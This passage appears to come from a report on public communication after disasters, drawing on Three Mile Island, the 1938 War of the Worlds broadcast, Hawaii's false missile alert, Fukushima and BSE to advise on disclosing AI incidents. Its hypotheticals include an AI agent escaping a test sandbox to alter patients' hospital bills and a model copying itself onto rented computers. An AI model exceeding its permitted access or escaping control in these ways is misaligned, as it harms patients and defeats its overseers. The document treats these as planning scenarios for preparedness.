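The comparison in the first two rows is rough, because the October 1978 figures come from the pollster Harris and the others in those rows from *The New York Times* and CBS. But it suggests that the whole fall in support for a local plant happened at least five months before the film came out. The safety question is better evidence, because Harris asked it both times. A popular film and the country's worst nuclear accident together raised the share who thought the plants "not so safe" by two points. The share who called them "very safe" fell by five points, mostly because people moved to "somewhat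 safe".

Support for building more plants also rose and fell with the news. According to Resources for the Future, supporters' lead over opponents in the Harris polls shrank from 26 points to 1 just after the accident, then recovered to 19 by August. The lead fell again when the Kemeny Commission published its report in late October, and stood at 12 the following January. The film's release seven months earlier cannot easily explain this second fall.

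People who lived nearby might have reacted differently from the country as a whole. In June 1980, Field Research Corporation's *Public Opinion in Pennsylvania Toward the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1980) asked 2,033 adults in the state to recall their main feelings as the news came out. Within five miles of the plant, 37% mentioned evacuation plans or preparing to leave, 33% mentioned fear or worry, 27% said they were confused or heard conflicting reports, and 26% said they were sceptical or not bothered. The film does not appear among the categories of answers, and only 4% in this area gave an answer that fitted none of them. These results do little to rule out an influence that people did not notice, and respondents were recalling events from 15 months earlier. The utility and its parent company paid for the survey, though they had little reason to hide any mention of a film that the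 industry disliked.

About half of the people within 25 miles of the plant recalled being frightened for their safety, compared with a third in the rest of Pennsylvania. *The China Syndrome* was showing across the country, so fear that came mainly from the film should have depended less on where people lived. The film may still have made the danger more vivid for people near the plant.

The Kemeny Commission traced the fear of nuclear energy to the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and to the fact that nobody can see, hear or smell radiation. These causes probably explain part of the fear, but they cannot explain why it changed over time. Walker reports that in February 1956, little more than a decade after the bombs, 69% of Americans had "no fear" of a nuclear plant in their community. The long public argument over nuclear power in the 1970s came between that poll and the film.

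### How much did the official messages matter?

There is stronger evidence for blaming officials than for blaming the film for how the public reacted. In the Field Research Corporation survey, 75% of people within five miles of the plant said events had confused them, and 52% said they had been frightened. Among people in the state who lived more than 25 miles away, 63% said they had been confused. These figures don't show that the confusion caused the fear, or even that the same people felt both, but a week of conflicting instructions very likely made some people decide to leave.

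People also rated the sources they had heard very differently. In the NRC's survey in July and August 1979, 57% found the governor's information useful or extremely useful, and 57% said the same of information from the NRC, which Walker takes to mean Denton. Only 11% said this of Metropolitan Edison, and 60% called its statements "totally useless". All three were talking about the same accident to people who had the same opportunity to see *The China Syndrome*. This suggests that the film did not simply teach viewers to distrust everyone connected with nuclear power, because the NRC's rating should then have suffered too.

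Local residents rated the NRC favorably even though it was responsible for the false alarm about the bubble. Denton also made mistakes, such as predicting in April that the reactor would reach a cold shutdown within ten days. Residents seem to have forgiven an official who made mistakes but faced them in person more readily than a company that had said there was little to worry about. They may also have distrusted the company simply because it owned the plant, which makes the two hard to compare. Americans as a whole rated the NRC's performance less favorably, with 44% positive and 41% negative.

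Some of the fear came from the accident itself rather than from the messages about it. Part of the core had melted, and for several days nobody knew how the accident would end, so a parent who drove away on Friday made a reasonable choice with the information available. Clearer statements might have led fewer people to leave, or led more to leave on Wednesday, when the utility was playing down the accident, so nobody can say how many of the 144,000 who left would have stayed.

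### How an AI incident would differ

Radiation was a known physical hazard. The state's doctors could refuse to hand out potassium iodide because the estimated doses were more than a hundred times lower than the agreed dose at which it became worthwhile. No such threshold exists for an AI agent that has crossed a boundary. If the hospital agent alters forty patients' bills, experts can count the bills, but they have no agreed way to judge how close the agent came to doing something worse.

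The Three Mile Island accident happened in one place, so officials could draw a circle around the plant, and people inside it could protect themselves by leaving. Moving away doesn't protect people from an AI agent that has reached the internet. Those affected may be customers of one company scattered over several countries, so a statement has to tell readers how to find out whether they are affected. Otherwise, someone who hears that an AI system has "escaped" may worry as much as the people whose records it changed.

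The NRC had licensed the reactor and employed engineers who understood it, so it could send an expert like Denton. AI incidents often have no equivalent. AISI tests some companies' models but does not license them, and in the first hours the developer may be the only organisation that can read the agent's logs. The public would then be relying on the developer, the counterpart of Metropolitan Edison, which residents in 1979 found the least useful source.

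Exposure is harder to compare. Instruments could measure radiation after the accident, so scientists could eventually give the people of central Pennsylvania a figure, 9 millirems, and tell them that their doses had been small. An AI system's logs can be more exact, since they may show which patient's bill changed and when. But the logs can also be incomplete, or the agent may have acted on a computer that kept none. The company can then tell patients what it has found and which systems it has not yet been able to check, but it has no comparable figure to give them.

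## Do people panic when they are told the truth?

Pennsylvania's officials decided against handing out potassium iodide in 1979, partly because they thought it might cause panic. Governments and companies often give the same reason for saying little about a danger, but sociologists who study disasters have found little evidence that people react this way. People who learn that they are in danger mostly look for more information, call their families and try to protect themselves. Afterwards they may be furious with whoever was responsible. A better argument for caution is that alarming news can do harm even when nobody panics.

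### What counts as panic

People use "panic" to describe anything from a sleepless night to a stampede. In *The Sociology of Panic*, Quarantelli (2001) distinguishes two meanings of the word in research. The older one is extreme fear without a real cause. The other is a kind of behaviour in which people run for their lives and break even the strongest social rules, as when parents leave their small children behind. By the second definition, the families who drove away from Three Mile Island together were not panicking, however frightened they were.

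Quarantelli, a sociologist at the University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center, reports that most scholars think panic is rare, brief and usually limited to a handful of people. Clear cases are hard to find even among soldiers in battle. One influential study of a nightclub fire that killed 160 people and a rock concert stampede that killed 11 found that most of the people caught up in them cooperated with one another. Clarke (2002) describes a US government survey of German and Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War, which found little chaos apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm. Mawson (2005) likewise concludes that people in danger tend to help each other.

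*Common Misconceptions about Disasters* explains that panic is unusual because people normally panic only when they think that they are about to be trapped in a confined space, that the ways out are closing quickly, that flight is their only chance and that nobody can help them. If there is no way out, as in a sunken submarine, people tend not to panic. The Disaster Research Center studied more than 500 events and found that panic had very little practical importance in them.

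Someone who reads that an AI agent has altered hospital bills meets none of these conditions. So panic in this sense is very unlikely after an announcement about an AI incident, although nearly all the evidence comes from physical disasters.

The finding is narrower than it may sound. If panic means only desperate flight that ignores other people, the definition excludes much of what officials worry about, including jammed telephone lines, empty shelves and queues outside banks. These can cause real trouble even when everyone involved behaves sensibly. Some researchers would drop the word "panic" because other terms describe the same behaviour more precisely.

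### The Martians of 1938

The usual counterexample is Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, H. G. Wells's novel about an invasion from Mars, which CBS broadcast on 30 October 1938. It began as a programme of dance music, interrupted by increasingly alarming news bulletins. CBS announced four times during the show that it was fiction, but according to *"Jitterbugs" and "Crack-pots"* (Potter, 2003), 40% to 50% of listeners had tuned in late. The next day's newspapers reported terror across the country.

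The psychologist Hadley Cantril gave those reports the appearance of scientific support. In *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), he set out to explain why such an improbable story had frightened at least a million people. A 2008 article by the media historian Michael Socolow, reprinted in Serendip's *Notes Towards Day 27 (Tues, Apr. 24)*, disputes this figure.

In a poll six weeks after the broadcast, 12% of people said they had heard it, which would mean almost 12 million listeners. Socolow considers this far too high, because fewer than four million had listened to Welles's programme the week before and the play had become famous by the time of the poll. Cantril estimated six million. Of those who told the poll they had listened, 28% had taken the bulletins for real news, and about 70% of that group had been "frightened or disturbed". Applying these percentages to six million listeners gives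 about 1.2 million people. An audience of four million gives fewer than 800,000, and both figures include anyone who felt uneasy for a few minutes.

Most of the book's vivid stories came from interviews with 135 people, all in New Jersey. Cantril's team had picked more than 100 of them because the play had upset them. The team also tried to trace frightened people named in the newspapers and found fewer than six, Socolow told WNYC Studios in 2013. In the same interview, he cited a survey taken during the broadcast, in which 98% of people were listening to something else or had the radio off. A CBS survey the next morning found that hardly anyone had heard the play and that those who had knew it was a drama.

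Pooley and Socolow (2018), in *When Historians Traffic in Fake News*, estimate that the War of the Worlds broadcast frightened fewer than 50 Americans into fleeing outdoors, and some of them may have been reacting to a worried relative's telephone call. The estimate covers only people who fled, so hundreds of thousands could still have been scared at home, but it is far too small to support the legend of mass flight. Newspapers reported no deaths or serious injuries, according to the BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic*.

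Newspapers had a motive to exaggerate the panic. Bunk's *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic* argues that radio had taken much of their advertising during the Depression, and that they used the play to persuade advertisers and regulators that broadcasters were irresponsible.

Many people did call the police. Potter cites an estimate that New York's police headquarters received more than 2,000 calls in 15 minutes. Socolow regards such calls as a reasonable way to check an odd report. Nobody knows how many of the callers were terrified. The city manager of Trenton, New Jersey, complained that the calls had crippled the police department's communications for about three hours. Even if every caller was calm, anyone with a real emergency in Trenton that evening might have struggled to reach the police.

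A Swedish station ran a similar experiment with a fictional news programme about an accident at a nuclear plant. Within an hour, other media were reporting widespread panic. According to Quarantelli, a systematic survey then found that fewer than 10% of the audience had believed the programme, fewer than 1% had acted on it, and nobody had fled.

### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

Most listeners in 1938 knew they were hearing a play, so their calm is weak evidence of how people react to a threat they believe in. A false alarm in Hawaii provides better evidence. At 8:07 on the morning of 13 January 2018, the state's emergency agency sent an alert that a ballistic missile was on its way. The agency told people to take shelter immediately and said that this was not a drill. An employee had mistaken a drill for an attack.

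A real missile would have arrived within about 15 minutes. Officials corrected the false alert on social media after 13 minutes, but took 38 minutes to send a second message to people's phones. *The Hawaii nuclear alert* (Gissing and Avci, 2018) attributes the delay to local officials' belief that they needed federal approval to cancel the alert.

Many people had good reason to believe the warning, since North Korea had been testing missiles and threatening the United States for months. Gissing and Avci analysed media interviews with 207 people who had received the warning, and 36 mentioned these tensions as a reason for trusting it. The researchers say the news had "primed" the population. In this case, the warning was believable because people knew about a real danger, not because they had seen a film.

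Of the 207 people, 136 described doing something protective. Many tried to find shelter in the building they were in, often in the bathroom, while others gathered their families, packed supplies or called people to warn them. Fifty-one said they had felt fearful, 21 panicked and 13 calm. Eighteen did not know what to do. Those who said they felt panicked may have been describing a feeling rather than their behavior, and the paper reports no one abandoning a child or trampling a stranger.

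The University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, a survey of residents, found a slower response. Most respondents did not seek shelter at once, but first looked for more information on news sites and social media or watched what other people were doing, which disaster researchers call "milling". The two studies differ partly because Gissing and Avci count a telephone call as protective action, and partly because journalists tend to interview people with dramatic stories. Gissing and Avci list 70 accounts of people seeking shelter, about a third of their sample.

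If the missile had been real, hesitation would have been a bigger problem than panic. Someone who spent ten minutes looking for confirmation would have had hardly any time left to hide. DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues also found some fatalism in *Death was not in the agenda for the day* (2019), the published version of the Georgia research. Seven of Gissing and Avci's interviewees did nothing because they thought nothing would help.

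Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019), in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, compared 14,530 tweets about Hawaii's 2018 false missile alert from the 38 minutes before the correction and the 38 minutes after it. Before the correction, people tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on, asked whether it was true and expressed fear. After it, they were angry. They blamed the agency, asked how they could trust the next warning, and complained that nobody had told them how to shelter from a missile.

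### Officials who expect panic

If the public rarely panics, officials who plan for panic may do more damage than the public would. The sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess helped establish the idea of elite panic, officials' exaggerated fear that the public will panic and the harmful decisions this fear causes. *Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) describes how powerful people can fear panic in others, cause it, or panic themselves. Its examples include Clarke and Chess's own research on the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. They call their argument "evocative, not definitive", which is fair, because examples chosen to illustrate an idea can't show how often it happens.

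Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) argues that in the early months of COVID-19, leaders in several countries tried to keep their people from being afraid. When the lockdowns came, people in Wuhan, Milan and New York were frightened, but they did not riot or loot. The piece is an essay in a political magazine, so it is better evidence of how people in those cities behaved than of what their leaders were thinking.

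The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant shows more clearly how withholding information can harm people. An earthquake and tsunami cut off the plant's power on 11 March 2011, and the fuel in three reactors melted. The Japanese government had a computer system, SPEEDI, that forecast where the wind would carry radioactive material. Officials ran it from the first day but did not publish a forecast until 23 March. In the meantime, thousands of people from the town of Namie had moved north-west to the district of Tsushima, believing it safer, and the wind carried some of the heaviest contamination in the same direction.

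In May 2011 Goshi Hosono, an adviser to the prime minister, said officials had been afraid of causing panic. They also had a technical excuse, because instruments at the plant had failed and SPEEDI's operators had to assume how much radiation was escaping. Official investigators later disagreed about how useful the forecasts would have been. But people choosing between two roads could have used even a rough wind forecast, with a warning that nobody knew how strong the radiation would be.

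Meanwhile the plant's operator, TEPCO, avoided the word "meltdown". On 14 March its president, Masataka Shimizu, sent a note to an executive at a press conference with an instruction not to use it. The company spoke of "core damage" instead and did not acknowledge the meltdowns until May. In 2016 it admitted that its own manual had contained a definition under which it could have announced a meltdown within days. An outside panel reported Shimizu's instruction that June, and Naomi Hirose, by then TEPCO's president, apologised and accepted that it had been a cover-up.

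It is less clear that fear of panic was behind this instruction. Shimizu had apparently said that it came from the prime minister's office, but Naoto Kan, then prime minister, denied this. A wish to protect the company or the government would explain the instruction equally well. Elite panic is generally difficult to establish as an explanation, because officials who want to avoid blame can say they were trying not to alarm people, which sounds much better.

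The evacuees' radiation doses were probably too low to cause a detectable rise in cancer. But many had spent days in Tsushima without knowing about the radiation, and some feared for their children's health for years. Namie's mayor, Tamotsu Baba, compared withholding the forecasts to murder. Once people learned that officials had withheld them, they had good reason to doubt reassurances about food and soil, even accurate ones.

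### Harm without panic

Alarming people can still do harm, and in Hawaii fear alone did some damage. University of California, Irvine (2019) describes a study of 1.2 million tweets from 14,830 people, in which expressions of anxiety rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes until the official correction. Some people's anxiety stayed high for at least two days afterward, partly because they did not know whether to believe the correction. Tweets are a crude measure of what people feel, but the researchers had six weeks of earlier tweets for comparison, so they were not just counting people who always sounded anxious.

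A 1995 British warning about contraceptive pills is a stronger case against careless alarm. That October, the government's Committee on Safety of Medicines announced that certain newer pills carried roughly twice the risk of dangerous blood clots that older ones did. This was accurate, but the increase amounted to one extra clot a year for every 7,000 women, from about 1 on the older pills to about 2 on the newer ones.

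Many women heard only that the risk had doubled, and some stopped taking the pill. The number of abortions in England and Wales had been falling for several years, but in 1996 it was about 13,000 higher than in 1995. The warning may not account for the whole increase. Even if two million women had been taking the newer pills, the extra risk would have caused fewer than 300 clots a year. Pregnancy also carries a higher risk of clots than either kind of pill, so stopping probably put some women in more danger.

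Nobody panicked in the sociologists' sense. The women took a sensible precaution against a risk that the announcement had made sound much larger than it was. The two figures out of 7,000 women, with clear advice to keep taking the pill until they could switch, would have served them better. A hospital could cause similar harm if it announced that an AI agent had tampered with prescriptions but did not say which ones, because some patients might stop taking medicine that was correct.

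Fukushima complicates the case for speaking early, because the evacuation itself killed people. More than 50 patients from hospitals and nursing homes near the plant died during it or soon afterwards, some after hours on buses without medical care. Fukushima prefecture has attributed more than 2,300 deaths to indirect effects of the disaster, such as exhaustion, interrupted treatment and suicide. Some of those people had lost their homes to the tsunami rather than to the evacuation, but the prefecture recorded far more of these indirect deaths than its neighbours, which the tsunami hit harder.

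The government had ordered people near the plant to leave, so these deaths were not caused by people panicking and ignoring official advice. Even a true warning can lead to deaths if officials send away people who would be safer staying, or make no provision for moving those who have to leave. Bedridden patients would often have been safer spending a few days indoors with staff and supplies than being evacuated by bus.

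### What AI executives are preparing for

In October 2026, Curi reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a large cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said its teams rehearse a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

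"Public revolt" could mean panic, protective action or political anger. In a panic, people might trample each other in a rush to escape, but the research gives little reason to expect this from a cyberattack that people mostly experience as a blank screen or a dry tap. They would be much more likely to protect themselves and others by filling bathtubs, checking on elderly neighbours and queuing for cash, and most of this would help. Later, they might angrily demand that the government ban the technology or prosecute the people who built it.

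Bank runs are a harder case. Quarantelli leaves financial panics to economists, with some reason. If people think a bank will run out of money, each of them is right to withdraw their savings, but together they may cause the collapse they fear. If an AI agent shut down a bank's systems, the bank could therefore face a run even if every customer behaved rationally. Officials would have good reason to worry about what to tell customers in the first hours, although saying nothing might well start a run too.

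The planning Curi describes is mainly about anger. It focuses on educating members of Congress so that companies can influence the laws politicians turn to after a disaster. The planners assumed Democrats would emerge stronger from the November elections and move quickly to shut down AI. Curi doesn't mention any plan for telling people whether their savings are safe or their water is drinkable. Companies may still have such plans. Curi was writing about the backlash and could have left them out, and OpenAI's description of its exercises is broad enough to include them.

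Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, imagine a model that copies itself onto rented computers. Government planners can start with the questions the paper raises: who would detect the copying, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. Answers to these questions would help the public during the emergency, whereas a well-briefed Congress would mostly matter afterward.

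Political anger is much harder for a company to rule out than panic. Hawaii's residents were angry after a false missile alert that destroyed nothing, and people who had lost power or money because of an AI system would have far more reason to be. A company that keeps an incident quiet because "people would panic" may really be expecting them to be angry, and the research on panic does not show that they won't be. But anger can be useful to the public even when the organisation doesn't welcome it. After the false alert, Hawaii's emergency agency suspended its drills, required two people to approve any alert, and set up a way to cancel one within seconds.

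## How soon should an organisation speak when it does not yet know the facts?

A company that no longer expects panic still has a reason to wait, because in the first hours it often doesn't know what happened. The evidence mostly favours speaking anyway, as long as the first statement admits what the company doesn't yet know and doesn't promise safety. The evidence that this protects the company's reputation is weaker, even though most of the experiments measured reputation.

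### How people decide whom to blame

Timothy Coombs, a communication researcher, developed situational crisis communication theory (SCCT) to predict how a crisis will affect an organisation's reputation. It builds on a finding from psychology that people look for the causes of bad and unexpected events, and become angry if they think someone could have controlled those events. The more people hold an organisation responsible for a crisis, the worse they think of it and the less willing they are to buy from it or support it.

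Coombs sorts crises into three clusters and matches a response to each.

| Cluster | Typical events | Blame | Matched response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Natural disaster, product tampering, false rumour | Very weak | Give information and express concern; deny a rumour if it is false |
| Accident | Technical failure of equipment or a product | Low | "Diminish": explain that the organisation did not intend or could not control the event, or that the damage is limited |
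| Preventable (also called intentional) | Human error, or knowingly putting people at risk | Strong | "Rebuild": apologise and compensate |

People blame an organisation more if it has had a similar crisis before or has a reputation for treating people badly. Either can make them respond to a victim crisis as they would to an accident, or to an accident as if it had been preventable. A developer whose agents have escaped before should therefore apologise and offer compensation even for a purely technical failure.

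Coombs holds that an organisation must first tell people how to protect themselves, and then help them cope by explaining what happened and what it is doing to prevent a repeat, and by expressing concern for the victims. It should think about its reputation only after that.

An organisation has reasons not to apologise every time. Apologies and compensation are expensive, and in experiments a full apology after an accident protected an organisation's reputation no better than an excuse combined with the basic information. An unusually generous response can even make people suspect that the crisis is worse than they had thought. This is useful advice for a company, but a patient with a false bill may deserve an apology whether or not it helps the company's reputation. Coombs also accepts that the theory has limits. He writes in *Reflections on a meta-analysis*, a commentary on a statistical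 review of research on SCCT, that other guidance is sometimes better.

### An accident that becomes preventable

Suppose that on Monday the hospital finds false charges on forty patients' bills. The company that makes the agent suspects an intruder. If the company is right, the event is a kind of tampering and belongs in the victim cluster.

On Tuesday the company learns from the logs that its own agent made the changes during a test, after a software update reopened a connection between the sandbox and the hospital's server. This is a technical failure, so the company moves the event to the accident cluster. It then checks for anything that would increase the blame. It has had no similar incident and has treated its customers fairly, so it keeps the classification. Following Coombs, it tells patients how to check their bills, says what it is doing to prevent a repeat, and explains that nobody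 could have foreseen the failure.

On Friday a newspaper publishes emails from the spring. Two engineers had warned that updates kept reopening the connection, and a manager had delayed the repair to meet a release date. The company had knowingly taken a risk with other people's records, so the event now belongs to the preventable cluster, and the matched response is an apology with compensation. The company must also withdraw Tuesday's explanation, which was false.

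The facts about the bills stayed the same from Tuesday to Friday, but the company got into trouble because it chose an explanation before it had finished looking for the cause. On Tuesday it could have said that its agent had made the changes and that it was still investigating why the connection was open, a statement that would still have been true after the emails came out.

AI agents are also hard to place in these clusters. A developer may say that "the model acted on its own" and mean only that no employee told it to act. But the developer trained the model and decided where to test it, so a patient might reasonably think the developer is trying to blame the machine.

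### What is known, unknown and being done

*CERC* (2018), a manual of crisis and emergency risk communication from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), sets out a model for emergencies in which people need advice before anyone has the full facts. The model has six principles: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect.

The first two seem to conflict, since the quickest statement is rarely the most accurate. According to CDC, a statement can be accurate without being complete, as long as it separates the established facts from the open questions and explains how the organisation is trying to answer them. On Monday afternoon, the company could have said that forty bills were wrong, that it did not know who or what had changed them, and that it was checking the access logs.

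CDC divides an emergency into four phases:

- **Preparation:** the organisation drafts messages and tests them on the people who may need them, trains its spokespeople and decides who must approve a statement.
- **Initial:** it expresses empathy, explains simply who is at risk, tells people what they can do and describes its response.
- **Maintenance:** it gives more background, addresses groups with different risks separately and corrects rumours.
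- **Resolution:** it encourages people to stay alert, discusses what it has learned and revises its plan.

How soon an organisation can speak probably depends most on its preparation before the incident. If a statement needs approval from engineers, lawyers and the chief executive, and nobody has agreed on the order in which they approve it, the organisation can lose a day without learning anything new about the incident.

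A shorter checklist, the CDC's *Basic tenets of emergency risk communication*, advises officials to aim for "calm concern" and not to reassure people too much. It also advises them to acknowledge how awful it must be to hear that nobody can answer a question yet.

CDC's manual draws on psychology and lessons from past emergencies, but its principles are not all equally well supported. For example, CDC says that people often come to prefer the first source they hear, but cites no experiment for this. Most of the manual's examples are also diseases, disasters and attacks that health officials did not cause, whereas an AI developer would often be explaining its own mistake.

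### Breaking the bad news first

Researchers call it "stealing thunder" when an organisation reveals its own bad news before others do. The idea comes from the courtroom, where a lawyer may mention a client's criminal record before the other side can. In a typical experiment on companies, all participants read about the same invented crisis, but half learn that the company announced it and half that a journalist or another outsider did. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen reported one such experiment in 2005, in which participants found the company more credible when it had spoken first.

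In *Crisis response and crisis timing strategies, two sides of the same coin* (2012), An-Sofie Claeys and Verolien Cauberghe varied who revealed a crisis and how the company responded. When an outsider revealed it, the company had to give a response such as an apology, as well as objective information, to protect its reputation. When the company revealed the crisis itself, the information was enough, because people found the company more credible. If this also holds for AI, a developer that discloses an incident first can leave the question of blame open while it investigates, but one exposed by a newspaper must respond to an accusation.

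More detail about the wrongdoing tends to strengthen the effect, but an organisation may have few details early on. In six experiments on confessions by people such as doctors and politicians, those who explained why they were confessing, or how they had realised what they had done wrong, seemed more trustworthy, though no more expert. A company may partly make up for missing details by explaining how it discovered the incident, which it usually knows well before it knows the cause.

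The advantage of speaking first disappears in some conditions:

- **A good reputation.** *Softening the blow* (2013) found that self-disclosure considerably reduced the damage for some companies, but made no difference for those with a good reputation.
- **An obvious motive.** Lee, in *Weathering the crisis*, found that stealing thunder worked better when people did not notice that the company was trying to persuade them. It also did not make the crisis seem any less severe.
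- **A harmful product.** In another experiment, self-disclosure helped a brand after a moral failure but gave it no advantage when its product had harmed people.

Lee found that the tactic worked best on people who were already attached to the brand, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that well-regarded companies gain nothing from it. Culture may also matter. Zhou and Shin's *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work* compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western settings and concluded that the tactic may not be equally effective everywhere, but six pairs are too few to show why. *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication* (2021) collected the views of 286 Koreans, some of whom regarded self-disclosure as selfish.

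The experiments also leave out the choice that most tempts a company, which is to stay silent because it thinks nobody will ever find out. They compare a company that tells the public with one that an outsider exposes, so the public finds out either way. *How to tell the crisis* describes a familiar conflict in which crisis teams want quick and full disclosure, while lawyers worry about how a spokesperson's words could be used against the company. Reputation alone may not persuade a company to speak if it expects the incident to stay secret, which is one argument for legal deadlines.

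### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Many officials and scientists worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people.

In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing one number, such as the number of unemployed people in the United Kingdom (1,484,000). One group saw only that figure. A second also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The first two scores did not differ significantly. Trust in the people who wrote the report was almost the same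 with or without the range, but fell from 4.55 to 4.19 with the vague sentence.

The table combines the results of the four online experiments. It gives the change, in standard deviations, compared with stating no uncertainty. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| What people rated | Numerical range | Vague sentence |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
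| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

So giving a range barely reduces trust in the source, and even the vague sentence reduces it only a little. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people did not see the number as significantly more or less uncertain, perhaps because they could not judge whether a range was wide. The fourth experiment tested a contentious topic, using a national sample and figures on immigration. People's views on immigration affected how far they trusted the number, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

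The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% to the headline figure of 3.9% did not significantly change readers' trust in the figure or in the statisticians. In another version, adding only the word "estimated" did not make the figure seem significantly less certain. A company that writes "an estimated forty patients" may therefore think it has warned readers that the number is uncertain, when most of them will miss the warning.

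An organisation would do better to say "between 40 and 65 patients" than "the number may change", but it needs a basis for the upper figure. If it has not yet checked two other hospitals, it should name them rather than invent a range that covers them. The experiments are less helpful about causes, because participants were judging official statistics. "We do not know why the agent did this" cannot be written as a range, and it may worry people far more than an imprecise unemployment figure.

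### "Safe to eat"

Britain's experience with BSE, or mad cow disease, shows what can happen when officials leave out uncertainty. BSE is a fatal brain disease that spread among British cattle. The government repeatedly told people that beef was safe to eat. On 20 March 1996 it announced that BSE had probably passed to humans, in whom it causes variant CJD, also a fatal brain disease. By the time a public inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips reported in October 2000, more than 80 people had died or were thought to be dying, most of them young.

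The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) found that the British government had not lied to the public about BSE. The government sincerely believed the risk to humans was remote, and it wanted to prevent an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry still called its campaign of reassurance "a mistake". When the government announced that BSE had probably spread to humans, people felt betrayed and lost confidence in its statements about risk.

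Some officials said beef was safe without mentioning that its supposed safety depended on precautions, which had been introduced in case BSE could infect people. The BSE Inquiry found that this omission gave the impression that BSE could not infect people at all. As scientists learned more, the government did not tell the public that infection now seemed more likely, although it did not hide the scientists' findings.

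Even the word "safe" caused confusion. Sir Kenneth Calman, a former chief medical officer who had signed several of the statements, told the inquiry that he had meant negligible risk rather than no risk. According to FWi's *Safe beef 'did not mean zero risk'* (1998), he pointed out that nobody expects a "safe" driver never to have an accident. People do use the word that way, but someone buying mince for their children would not have known which risk Calman considered negligible, or how sure he was.

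The reassurance may have endangered people as well as misled them. The BSE Inquiry found that many people did not believe BSE threatened human life, and that this affected how rigorously they carried out the precautions. Nobody had told the people enforcing the rules that humans might be at risk. An abattoir worker who thinks a rule protects only cattle has less reason to remove every scrap of infected tissue. The same could happen in a company that announces its agent is contained while its engineers are still looking for copies on other machines.

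Officials could have said during the BSE crisis that they thought the risk was remote but were not certain, and that the precautions were there in case they were wrong. After the inquiry, the new Food Standards Agency adopted roughly this approach. Just Food quotes its chairman, Sir John Krebs, as promising that "when there is uncertainty and risk, we say so". BSE is only one case, however, and the public would have been angry about the deaths even if officials had been frank from the start.

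### When the first statement is wrong

The best argument for waiting is that early statements are often false and corrections don't fully work. Psychologists have shown the limits of corrections with an invented report of a warehouse fire. People first read that paint and gas cylinders had been stored carelessly in a cupboard, and later that the cupboard had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint when asked why there was so much smoke. Similarly, a company that wrongly blames an intruder may find people still talking about hackers a month after it corrects the mistake. Corrections work better when they supply another cause.

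This is a good reason not to guess at causes, but a weaker reason to say nothing. Suppose the company reports 40 false bills on Monday and corrects the number to 65 on Thursday. If it said on Monday that no other patients were affected, it falsely reassured 25 people for three days, and some may have paid a false bill because of it. If it said "at least 40" and asked all the hospital's patients to check their bills, it warned those 25 people. If it had waited until Thursday to be certain, all 65 would have gone three days without a warning.

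The harm a false alarm does depends on what it leads people to do. A patient who checks a correct bill loses ten minutes, but one who stops taking a correct prescription could become seriously ill. So a company that is unsure should give early advice that will do little harm if it proves unnecessary. For example, it could ask patients to keep taking their prescriptions while they confirm them with a pharmacist.

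A correction also has to reach the people who heard the mistake. In Hawaii, officials corrected the false missile alert on social media well before they sent a second message to people's phones. Old statements keep circulating, as outdated information about the hydrogen bubble did at Three Mile Island. If an organisation puts the date and time on every statement and identifies the earlier one it replaces, readers can at least tell which is current.

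Corrections can still damage trust. If the number of patients rises from 40 to 65 to 200, people may reasonably conclude that the company always starts low, even if each figure was honest. The company can reduce this risk by saying from the start which way the number is likely to move. Saying "We expect to find more" on Monday does little harm and makes Thursday's figure less of a surprise.

### Who should make the announcement

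Most experiments on crisis messages change what the company says or when, so they reveal little about whether the same message would work better coming from a regulator or an independent expert. Coombs suggests that people who hear competing accounts choose the one from the source they find most credible. Residents near Three Mile Island rated the governor and the nuclear regulator far above the power company, but the three had not said the same things, and the company had made some of the worst mistakes.

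There is some evidence about who in a company should speak. *Crisis leadership*, a review of more than 30 crises, concludes that the chief executive should step forward when earlier statements need revising or when people question the organisation's integrity. In the hospital case, this would mean leaving Monday's statement to someone who understands the logs and having the chief executive correct it on Friday.

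Officials are not always more reliable than companies. The ministers who reassured the public about beef were independent of any one farm, but their ministry was responsible for both farming and food safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* gives protecting beef exports as one reason for the reassurance, though the inquiry found that the ministry had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers. Even an official without such a conflict may know too little about what happened. After an AI incident, a regulator who speaks early may only be repeating the developer's account, and people could mistake this for a second opinion. It would be more informative for the developer to announce the incident and for an outside expert to say later which parts of the account they have checked against the logs.

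### From invented companies to AI developers

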